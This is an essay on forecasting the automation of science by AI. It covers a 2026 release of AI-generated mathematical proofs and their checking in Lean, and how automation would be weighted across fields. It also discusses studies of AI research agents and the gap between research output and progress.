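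The most prominent result, produced outside the standard procedure, concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros from any strip of fixed width beside that line. The model's 199-page paper claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. It follows that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most about *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10¹⁶, that is around 10¹⁴, ignoring constants and smaller factors, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give around 10⁸. A reader can see from this what the theorem establishes and how far it falls short of the hypothesis without knowing why it is true.

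### What had been checked by late November

OpenAI released versions of many proofs that the proof assistant Lean can check. Each version gives the definitions, the theorem statement and the proof in code. OpenAI's announcement did not include a count of these versions, but by 10 October Leech and colleagues were reporting from the company's online repository that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* specifies that the percentage refers to main results, not manuscripts. With one main result per family, that is about 156 results.

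The share was lower than in OpenAI's previous large release. Quartz (2026) reported that the company had published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August, with complete Lean proofs for all ten.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. It also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair the argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published on 29 November, still reported three withdrawals and put the share with Lean versions at about 42%, citing the repository. Either the share had hardly changed in seven weeks or the outlet was repeating an October figure. The withdrawal rate is low, but it reflects only errors that people had found. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was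 most concerned about the proofs without Lean versions.

A Lean proof guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the formal definitions. Suppose somebody formalises Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. Lean would accept a one-line proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. A person would have to notice that the proved statement is not Goldbach's conjecture. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed as of 10 October that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. They were less worried about the zeta result, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard mathematical library.

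The written paper may also differ from the Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a study in which a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. If so, a mathematician who works through the paper to learn why the theorem holds is not studying the argument the computer checked.

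The clearest example of a result that experts accepted without understanding it came a month later. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the first part of another Millennium problem. The claim was that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee checked that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. The physicists were confident that the theorem held but largely did not know why, and they wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language, which OpenAI had not yet made public.

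### Reading the proofs

Several experts who tried to read the October papers gave up. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In an essay published in Portuguese by Superinteressante as *“Matematicalipse”?*, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was less negative about the citations, though, and thought they were better in the papers he had looked at.

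These are the impressions of a few people who read a few papers, and bad writing is a weak basis for the objection. OpenAI has promised clearer exposition in future releases, and its next model may well provide it. But even a well-written proof takes people time to absorb. As an illustration, if three mathematicians needed six months to understand one family of results well enough to teach it, all 372 would take 558 person-years. At three hours each, the model's work comes to about 1,100 hours, or 47 days of continuous running, excluding time spent on problems it failed to solve. Better exposition could greatly reduce the time people need and still leave it far longer than the model's.

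OpenAI said it would fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results. It had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians and physicists at the Institute for Advanced Study, who called publication a first step towards human understanding. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group also said its involvement did not validate the results.

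Mathematicians, and perhaps machines, built on the results before fully understanding them. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta theorem, and Leech and colleagues found follow-up work on it elsewhere within days. Another manuscript claims to settle a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the release, both unconfirmed at the time. If each of the three arguments independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the whole proof would have about an 86% chance of being right. Longer chains of results would be even less reliable unless people or machines checked each one. A reliable Lean proof of each result would remove most of this risk. People can also find errors by understanding the proofs, but this is slower.

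### Changing standards of understanding

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In his reply, which Proofs and Prompts reprinted, he agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation, and later to proofs that rely on computers. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages by many people, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. Nguyen therefore regards a formally checked machine proof as one more tool they can build on. Interpreting such a proof might take many mathematicians, he says,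 and this could force them to decide what is worth understanding.

Heidari and Mohseni respond to the comparison by arguing that when a mathematician uses a theorem on trust, or a proof is too long for one person, the understanding still exists among people, who can explain it and answer for it. Their example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof, and came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the checking program, whereas an AI proof may come with no strategy that anyone understands.

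The difference is real, but it may not last for any particular theorem. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. People who know Balaban's work therefore have a starting point for understanding it. Heidari and Mohseni would call the result verified but not yet understood, which leaves open how long that will remain true.

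Gowers questions the premise that the aim of mathematics is understanding. He thinks mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want to understand and value problems as a means to that. He considers the mixture a good thing, and he did not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that they had the wrong attitude. (He has had early access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him.) He agrees with the medallists that mathematics faces a crisis. But if he is right about the spectrum, treating understanding as the aim of mathematics is a preference that many, but not all, mathematicians share. A correct machine proof gives those at the problem-solving end much of what they wanted, although it leaves them less to do.

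M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose response appeared alongside Nguyen's, accepts that mathematics is about understanding but finds the medallists' complaint one-sided. Universities have long judged mathematicians by their lists of papers, and he thinks it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. His point weakens the claim that mathematicians have always treated proved theorems as a mere proxy for understanding, at least in hiring, but it doesn't show that the proxy was a good one.

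### Lithium

People have often used discoveries long before they understood them. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium salts calmed patients with mania. He had tried them after noticing, while testing a different idea, that they made guinea pigs lethargic. Later trials confirmed the benefit, and doctors still prescribe lithium although researchers have not settled how it works. Heidari and Mohseni cite lithium as an example, along with general anaesthesia, which surgeons relied on for more than a century without a full account of the mechanism. They would let people use a treatment an AI system found if trials showed that it worked, and would label it "verified" until somebody could explain it.

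An effective dose of lithium is close to a poisonous one, so patients need regular blood tests. Chemists have little to guide them in designing a safer replacement because they don't know what lithium does in the brain. Even so, a patient who avoids another episode of mania has received the main benefit, whether or not anyone can explain how the drug works.

Very few of the mathematical results are useful in this direct way. Leech and colleagues judge that the zeta theorem has no practical value. It makes certain algorithms reliable without random choices, but the random versions are already fast. Witten called the Yang–Mills proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. The newsletter thezvi discusses a claimed improvement in multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers), an operation that takes up much of the world's computing. For *n*-by-*n* matrices,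 the number of steps grows as *n*^2.25 with the new method, compared with about *n*^2.37 before. At *n* = 10,000, the new method would take about a third as many steps, all else being equal. But such methods usually have huge fixed overhead, and nobody had found a case where this one was faster in practice.

So the reply that results are useful is strongest for a drug or a material and weakest for pure mathematics, where AI has the most impressive record. A theorem with no direct use is valuable mostly because people enjoy understanding it or because it helps to prove other theorems. The medallists' complaint is about the enjoyment of understanding. A correct theorem can still help to prove others even if no human understands it.

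### Whether mathematics has reached the milestone

If science by definition includes human understanding, then the model that produced the October papers did not automate mathematics, and no machine ever could. Heidari and Mohseni, who consider admitting AI systems to the scientific community, argue that even if an AI member understood a theorem perfectly, its understanding would not be human understanding. Even if a machine wrote the best textbook ever written, a person would still have to read it to gain that understanding. A milestone that no machine can reach by improving is no use for dating AI progress. The definition would also exclude work that everybody calls science. The psychiatrists who ran the lithium trials were doing science when they showed that the drug worked, even though they could not explain how it did.

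The evidence from 2026 is strong for a forecaster whose milestone is that AI can settle open problems that leading mathematicians care about. The medallists grant this, and they have little reason to flatter OpenAI. The evidence for something as broad as Karnofsky's PASTA, even within mathematics, is much weaker. The model produced no published result on about nine problems in ten. People still had to check that formal statements meant what was intended, and OpenAI had not published the list of failures, which Sutherland wants to see. Who chose the questions is also unclear. According to Infobae, several mathematicians found some of them so specialised that they suspected the model had posed them, and OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked.

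The objection is stronger as a claim about what the milestone is worth. Heidari and Mohseni contrast their account of scientific progress with one on which progress is the accumulation of knowledge, so every correct proof adds to it. On their account, a correct proof is only potential progress until people can explain it, challenge it and build on it. Supporters of the two accounts could agree about every error in the 722 manuscripts and still disagree about how far mathematics advanced on 6 October. A forecast of "faster progress in mathematics" should therefore specify whether it means more theorems or more understanding, since the number of theorems can now grow much faster than understanding.

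Heidari and Mohseni also argue that human understanding of results has a practical use, because it helps a community notice when the systems it relies on go wrong. If people lost this skill, they could not easily get it back. In one experiment they cite, people who learned a new programming library with AI assistance later understood it less well and were worse at finding bugs, and they had not saved significant time. In mathematics, Lean can take over part of the checking, so a shortage of human understanding need not stop machines from proving further theorems. Biologists have no equivalent program for checking an unexplained result. Trials can show that a drug works in the patients who took it, but without a known mechanism it is harder to predict what the drug will do in a child or in combination with another drug.

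## Whether one milestone can cover different fields and kinds of research work

A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, while testing a drug in patients can take years, so AI is unlikely to take over mathematics and medicine at the same time. That is awkward for anyone who wants to put one date on the automation of science. The aggregation objection goes like this:

1. "Science" covers many fields and many kinds of task, which AI will automate at different times.
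2. To give a single date, a forecaster has to decide how much each field and each task counts.
3. No fact about science or about AI makes one set of weights the correct one.
4. So the date depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

Few people dispute that some scientific fields are easier to automate than others. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research systems, reports that automation has gone much faster in the computational and formal sciences, where most of the work already happens in software. It predicts that scientific autonomy will be "domain-conditioned rather than universal". An earlier survey, *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025), found that systems which succeed in one field transfer poorly to fields with informal methods or fast-changing instruments.

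### What a result requires in four fields

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) limit their criticism to the natural sciences because a proof assistant can quickly check a result in pure mathematics once its proof is in formal code. They point out that one attempt to make a new material can take months, and that somebody then has to interpret the outcome before it counts as evidence.

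Machine learning research is almost as convenient for an AI system as mathematics, because an experiment usually requires code, data and enough computing power, all of which the system can access through a computer. But no program verifies the conclusion, so a researcher has to judge whether the comparison was fair and whether the data resembled the cases people care about.

*Automating the practice of science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that make a research task hard to automate: poor or disorganised inputs, a search too large for the available algorithms, a need for complicated hardware, and a goal that nobody can state precisely. Hardware is an obvious difficulty in drug discovery, which needs chemicals, living things and eventually patients, but it is not a complete barrier. Eve, a robot scientist built for the early stages of drug development, found that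 triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, might help against malaria. Such equipment can cost millions of dollars and seldom suits another field. Drug discovery is more heavily automated than materials science, but materials scientists have been able to adapt relatively little from it.

Social scientists may disagree about what they are measuring. In *Toward Responsible AI Scientists for Social Science*, Alizadeh, Margetts and colleagues give the example of socioeconomic status, which one study may measure by personal income, another by family income, and a third by a mix of income, wealth, education and occupation. Each choice reflects a theory of what status is, and sometimes a view of what ought to matter, so a system that learns by matching correct answers has few to learn from. Social scientists also study people, who must consent and can be harmed by a badly planned study. Alizadeh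 and colleagues worry that an agent that designs studies and collects data might bypass a university's required ethics review, perhaps without anyone intending it.

### Three dates from one forecast

Suppose a forecaster knew exactly how automation would proceed in these four fields. The table gives invented automation shares, meaning the fraction of research tasks that machines do.

| Field | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 |
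|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Machine learning | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Drug discovery | 30% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Social science | 40% | 70% | 90% | 95% |

To estimate when science as a whole will be 90% automated, the forecaster could weight the fields by number of papers, number of researchers or spending. Suppose machine learning has the most papers, social science the most researchers and drug discovery the highest spending. The weights in the next table are also invented and are listed in the order mathematics, machine learning, drug discovery, social science.

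| Weighting | Weights (%) | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 20, 60, 10, 10 | 72% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| Researchers | 10, 30, 20, 40 | 55% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Spending | 2, 28, 60, 10 | 46% | 73% | 87% | 97% |

For example, the 2035 figure weighted by papers is 0.2 × 100 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 70, or 93%. The machines do the same work under all three weightings, but the first year shown in which the figure passes 90% is 2035 when weighted by papers, 2040 by researchers and 2045 by spending.

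Automation would also change the weights. If AI helped the machine-learning field publish ten times as many papers in 2030, the automated share of research, weighted by papers, would rise from 72% to 79% even if machines took over no new tasks in any field. Weighting by spending could have the opposite bias, since a field may account for a smaller share of spending once machines make its research cheaper.

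A forecaster can avoid weights by requiring 90% in every field. The slowest field then determines the date, which is 2045 in this example. Karnofsky's PASTA comes close to this because it requires AI to automate every necessary activity.

### Two rejected papers

The figure of 100% for machine learning also depends on how tasks within the field are weighted, because they differ as much as repairing code and deciding when an idea has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how far agents could get with a whole project. They took questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether researchers can adjust a language model's "personality" trait by trait by changing its internal parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model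 that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new cases.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper fit for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. The research team stepped in only to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, to give them an extra day and to ask for more readable writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. A year earlier, in the *EXP-Bench* (2025) test, leading agents had completed only 0.5% of machine-learning experiments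 from start to finish. The tasks differed too much for a direct comparison, but engineering ability had clearly improved.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried several signals for its alarm and, when none worked, concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

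Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, a rerun of the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, failed in much the same ways, although this agent found realistic data to test its method on. The study is decent evidence about the models of mid-2026, but stronger models came out within months.

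An "automation share" for machine learning means little unless people specify what they are counting. If engineering takes up 80% of the working hours on projects like these two (an invented figure), the agents automated 80% of the work measured by hours but none of it measured by publishable papers. How much the remaining tasks would slow down the whole project is a separate question.

### Who chooses the problem

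Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents their questions, so the study didn't test whether AI can find questions worth asking. Bisht and colleagues think current agents depend on people for this. Their main example is the search for better solid electrolytes, the battery materials that ions travel through. Existing programs can generate candidate materials for almost any property a user specifies, but battery researchers first have to decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is holding the field back. They say much the same of AlphaFold, which solved a problem people had stated fifty years earlier. If choosing the problem is part of science, a system that only solves problems set by others has not automated science.

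Bisht and colleagues don't rule out AI scientists, but they argue that larger models and better tools won't be enough, partly because published papers leave out failed experiments and the unwritten judgement of experienced researchers. Their exemption for mathematics is also narrower than it might seem, because a proof assistant does not assess whether a theorem was worth proving.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR examined agents inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any company relied on them to set research agendas. The companies may have judged the agents bad at this, or they may have wanted to keep control, so the fact that people choose research problems now does not prove that machines can't.

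Kanke's own study tested the ability more directly by having six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing and propose small experiments. Other AI agents carried out the experiments, and AI judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. About two thirds of the experiments built on the paper the model had read, and only about 5% opened a new direction. The models were also poor at choosing among their own ideas. The proposal they ranked first was not measurably better than the one they wrote first. Since models share blind spots, human judges might have given lower ratings or valued different experiments.

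A much larger comparison suggests that AI falls further behind people in working out a concrete approach than in choosing a topic. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. It then compared how closely the proposals matched papers people published in those areas in 2026 with how closely those papers matched one another. The proposals reached only 18% of the human level. The agents took up many of the same tasks and methods as people did, and fell short mainly in the concrete approach. Because an unusual proposal might be an opportunity that people had missed, experts also rated proposals without knowing which were AI's, and they gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper.

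The comparison somewhat favours the human researchers, who could read one another's new work during 2026 while the agents could not. Even so, it fits the results on the two NeurIPS questions, where the agents' first ideas were sensible but they ran into trouble when those ideas needed reworking. The ability AI lacks may be better described as knowing what to do when the first plan fails than as choosing the problems.

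Models may also be able to learn judgement about research. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on signals such as citations to pick the better of two papers. It beat strong general-purpose models, and it also worked on later papers and on fields it had not seen in training. But picking between two finished papers is much easier than finding a question nobody has asked, and citations partly reflect how popular a topic already is.

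Musslick and colleagues give another reason why people might keep choosing research problems even if machines became good at it. Which questions deserve an answer depends on what a society needs, and one can argue that people should always have a say in that. Musslick and colleagues call this a goal-related rather than a technological bound on automation, and they regard how far automation will eventually go as an open empirical question. A forecaster should therefore specify whether the milestone counts the tasks machines can do or the tasks people actually hand over to them. If it counts the tasks handed over, a law requiring a person to sign every research plan could prevent the milestone from ever being reached.

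### A profile instead of a date

A forecaster could answer the aggregation objection by publishing a separate date for each field instead of a single date. This removes the need to weigh mathematics against medicine and gives readers more information. In the invented example, a patient waiting for a new drug could find what they want to know about automation in the table of four fields, but not in the table of weighted averages.

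But research within a single field also varies in how hard it is to automate. Social science looks like the hardest of the four fields to automate, yet *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that ran the whole cycle of theory, experiment and revision on one question in psychology, which was what sequences of coin flips look more random to people. Agents wrote theories as computer programs, picked the sequences that would best distinguish the theories, put the experiment online and recruited the participants. Collecting answers from 40 people took between 25 and 48 minutes. All three runs ended with a theory that fitted the answers better than four theories adapted from the literature, although in one run the improvement was slight.

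People had chosen the problem and supplied a strict template for the experiment, and Stanford's ethics board had approved it. Still, no single date could cover both this work and research into why civil wars start, which nobody can study by experiment. Alizadeh and colleagues note that AI agents can already reproduce published social-science findings with near-perfect accuracy, so even "social science with existing data" would have to be split into tasks. A profile detailed enough to be accurate could run to hundreds of rows, and a government that wanted to know when to prepare for rapid change would have to combine them again.

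### Counting only the fields that matter

A forecaster can choose the weights according to the consequence they care about. Someone worried that AI will speed up its own development can count machine learning and chip design and ignore sociology. OpenAI's milestones already work this way, since they cover only AI research, and Karnofsky names a short list of technologies he thinks would be enough to transform the world. The third premise of the objection then fails, because the purpose of the forecast makes some weights better than others.

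This works well when people know which research leads to the consequence, but often they don't. In 1990, a list of the fields that mattered for treating inherited disease might have left out research on the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR. Kirgis and colleagues raise a similar doubt about AI research itself. Faster progress may not require open-ended projects like the two they studied, because much of the work may consist of improving a measurable score, which agents already do well. If so, the two rejections are weak evidence about how soon AI could accelerate its own development. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their progress comes from each kind of work, but evidence could answer that question.

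### When every weighting agrees

Many useful words have no sharp boundary. The philosopher Kit Fine proposed in 1975 that a vague statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise. By that standard, in the invented example, "science is 90% automated" is false in 2030, when no field has reached 90%, and true in 2045, when all of them have. People can use the milestone in both years without agreeing on how much weight to give each field.

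The difficulty is that from 2035 until some time after 2040, when a forecaster would most like to announce the milestone, some weightings put science above 90% and others put it below. This disagreement may never end. If social science stays at 70% because people refuse to hand over the design of studies on human subjects, the share weighted by researchers could never exceed 88% (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70), even with the other three fields at 100%. The share weighted by papers would still pass 90% in 2035.

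How much the differences between fields and kinds of work matter depends on how uncertain the forecast already is. If a forecaster's estimate of when machines will take over drug discovery spans more than thirty years, a further ten-year disagreement about how to weight the different kinds of work matters little. But a forecaster who predicts that AI will automate science in March 2028 needs to specify which fields and which parts of the work the prediction covers.

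## Why more research output need not mean more progress

A forecaster who has decided which fields matter still needs a way to tell whether they are advancing. Counting papers is easy but can mislead. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor report that the rate of publication grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress held steady or slowed by every measure they could find. They call this the production-progress paradox.

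The objection to forecasts that AI will accelerate science rests on two claims. The first is that papers and researchers have multiplied without a matching rise in progress. The second is that AI will make papers easier to produce without removing whatever held progress back, so it will probably widen the gap between output and progress and might even slow science down. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, because whether AI would help depends on why progress failed to keep up.

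### Measuring progress

Scientific progress has no agreed unit, so Narayanan and Kapoor use several indirect measures. Papers and patents that break with earlier work make up a shrinking share of a growing total, and their number has stayed roughly constant. The variety of phrases in paper titles grew until the early 2000s and then stagnated. Scientists who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s judged the early ones about as important as the late ones. About 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in 1970 dated from the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015.

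The Nobel evidence is weaker than it looks. The committees give a fixed number of prizes each year, so if great discoveries came faster than prizes, winners would wait longer. The drop from 90% to 50% could therefore be a sign of more progress. The survey compared the importance of individual discoveries, not their number. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every measure has flaws. They think it is very clear that progress has fallen relative to the money and people that go into science, but less clear how the overall pace of progress has changed.

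The best-known measure comes from the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth that each of them produces. Its main example is Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept this up for decades, but doing so came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version (2017), they put the fall in research productivity at about 6.8% a year for chips and about 5% a year for crop yields. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Nearly all of that fall reflects the extra effort, because growth itself slowed by a factor of less than two.

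Guzey, Rischel and the pseudonymous blogger Applied Divinity Studies reply in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose more than 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Both definitions fit the history of chips equally well. Guzey and colleagues also reject total factor productivity, the part of economic output that extra labour and capital don't explain, which Bloom and colleagues use as their measure for the whole economy. It has been flat in Italy since 1970, although income per person has doubled and few people would conclude that Italian technology stood still.

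Bloom and colleagues conceded in their working paper that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In their later response to Guzey and colleagues, they say that ideas have no natural unit, and that they study exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. That seems the right choice for forecasting incomes, since people experience a raise as a percentage of what they already earn, but it makes the study weaker evidence about science. A forecaster who says that AI will make progress ten times faster also has to choose a unit of progress.

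### If ideas really are harder to find

AI could speed science up even if each discovery makes the next one harder. If a researcher's chance of success depends only on what people have already discovered, ten times as many researchers would make the same discoveries in a tenth of the time, however steeply the difficulty rises.

But human research effort would have grown anyway, so matching what people would have achieved on their own is harder. American research effort has grown by about 4.3% a year since the 1930s. If effort in biology grew at that rate for the next 50 years, it would total about 175 years of research at today's level. Fitting that into five years, the fast end of Amodei's forecast for biology, would take about 35 times today's effort. Fitting the next 100 years into ten would take about 170 times. These figures leave out duplicated work and experiments that can't be sped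 up. The many fast copies in Amodei's datacenter might supply that much thinking, so the rising difficulty of finding ideas doesn't refute him. But it does mean that forecasting ten times as many researchers is very different from forecasting a century of progress in a decade.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think harder problems are the main reason research productivity has fallen. They accept that a field's easy discoveries may run out, but point out that better tools keep opening new fields, such as genetics and computer science, with easy discoveries of their own. In the 1890s, some observers thought physics was nearly finished, shortly before quantum theory and relativity transformed it. However, research productivity also fell across the American economy as a whole, which includes the new industries that grew out of such fields. The cause could be either harder problems or a less efficient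 way of organising research, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

One explanation for the slowdown in science is that the remaining problems are hard. Narayanan and Kapoor find another more worrying, that science has slowed because it publishes so much. Forecasters need to know which explanation is right. If the remaining problems are hard, more research effort still helps, though less than it used to. But if the number of papers is itself the obstacle, AI that adds more of them makes the slowdown worse.

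### Rewards for quantity and limits on attention

Universities find it easier to count papers and grants than to judge progress, so they hire and promote partly by the count. An experiment on a molecule already considered important will probably yield a paper. A riskier experiment might take years and yield one paper or none. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research showing that biomedical scientists concentrate too heavily on familiar molecules, and that this tendency is growing. Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, said that modern universities wouldn't have considered him productive enough to employ.

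AI makes safe papers easier to produce without changing the reward for them. It might also make this reward system unworkable, because employers can learn little from a count of papers once anyone can produce them in bulk. Narayanan and Kapoor see a benefit in this, suggesting that universities may have to start rewarding contributions that are hard to automate, such as new theories. They report that some AI researchers already put their names to nearly 100 papers a year.

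Researchers can read only a limited number of papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that when too many papers appear at once, readers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know. Authors therefore stay close to the famous papers, and unfamiliar ideas compete for the little attention that remains. Chu and Evans tested this on about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, in 241 subjects.

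In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changes less from year to year as a field grows. The correlation between one year's ranking of the top 50 and the next year's is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

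Chu and Evans also scored papers for disruption. A paper scores highly if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, as though it had made that work unnecessary.

| Papers per year in the field | Share that are highly disruptive | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

The last column, calculated by multiplication, shows that a field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. That is a small increase for so much extra work, but the bigger field still produces more of them.

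Citations are also an uncertain guide to progress. AlphaFold does not count as disruptive, and a change in citation habits could lower disruption scores even if research were as original as ever. Chu and Evans note that one article from 1976 has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet hardly anyone would call the field stagnant. The article describes a way to measure small amounts of protein, which biologists need whatever they are studying. The study also does not prove that field size causes the pattern. Chu and Evans found that size made a difference beyond the passage of time, but they could not rule out another explanation, described in a supplement to the paper, in which a young field tries various approaches, settles on a fruitful one and grows because of it.

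A simplified example shows how limited attention could turn more output into less progress. A field publishes 10,000 papers a year, 2% of which contain a valuable idea. Its members read 5,000 of them, picked at random, and find about 100 of the 200 valuable ideas. AI then raises output to 100,000 papers a year, but only 1% of the additional papers contain a valuable idea. The number of valuable ideas rises to 1,100, but if the members still read 5,000 papers at random, they find only about 55.

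Defenders of AI can use the same example. If AI also let the field give 50,000 papers a competent reading, its members would find about 550 valuable ideas, more than five times as many as at the start. A machine that can read everything in every field has no need to rely on famous papers, and it could notice that a chemist has already solved a biologist's problem. Whether AI helps thus depends on whether it improves reading as much as it increases writing. (Machine readers might still share blind spots.)

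### Errors that spread

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to fill the literature with mistakes, because using an AI tool takes less skill than recognising when it has gone wrong, and referees rarely examine the code behind a paper. The most common problem they have documented is data leakage, in which a model's training data contain information about the cases later used to test it. The model then does well on the test but may fail on new cases.

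Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) counted 294 papers affected by data leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews* (2025), doubled the number of known cases and pointed to thousands more.

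These counts depend on how hard people look. According to *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, most of the fields on the list are medical, probably because medical researchers check one another's methods more carefully. In many fields, researchers who searched systematically found leakage in most of the studies they sampled. The totals therefore don't give an error rate for AI-based science as a whole, but they do show that the problem is widespread. The problem can also waste a lot of work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which had produced a tool that doctors could use.

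People made most of these mistakes with fairly simple models. A system as capable as the one Amodei describes ought to make fewer of them, and AI can already help find them, as it did for the thesis. The errors are good evidence that rapid adoption has harmed some fields, but they are little help in predicting what would happen after AI reached the milestone.

### Better predictions from a wrong theory

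Ancient and medieval astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions very well. When a prediction missed, they could add an epicycle, a small circle on top of a planet's main orbit. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI will give many sciences the equivalent of epicycles, because a model that predicts well from past data removes some of the pressure to replace a bad theory. They cite an experiment in which an AI model trained on 10 million planetary orbits predicted orbits accurately without learning the law of gravity.

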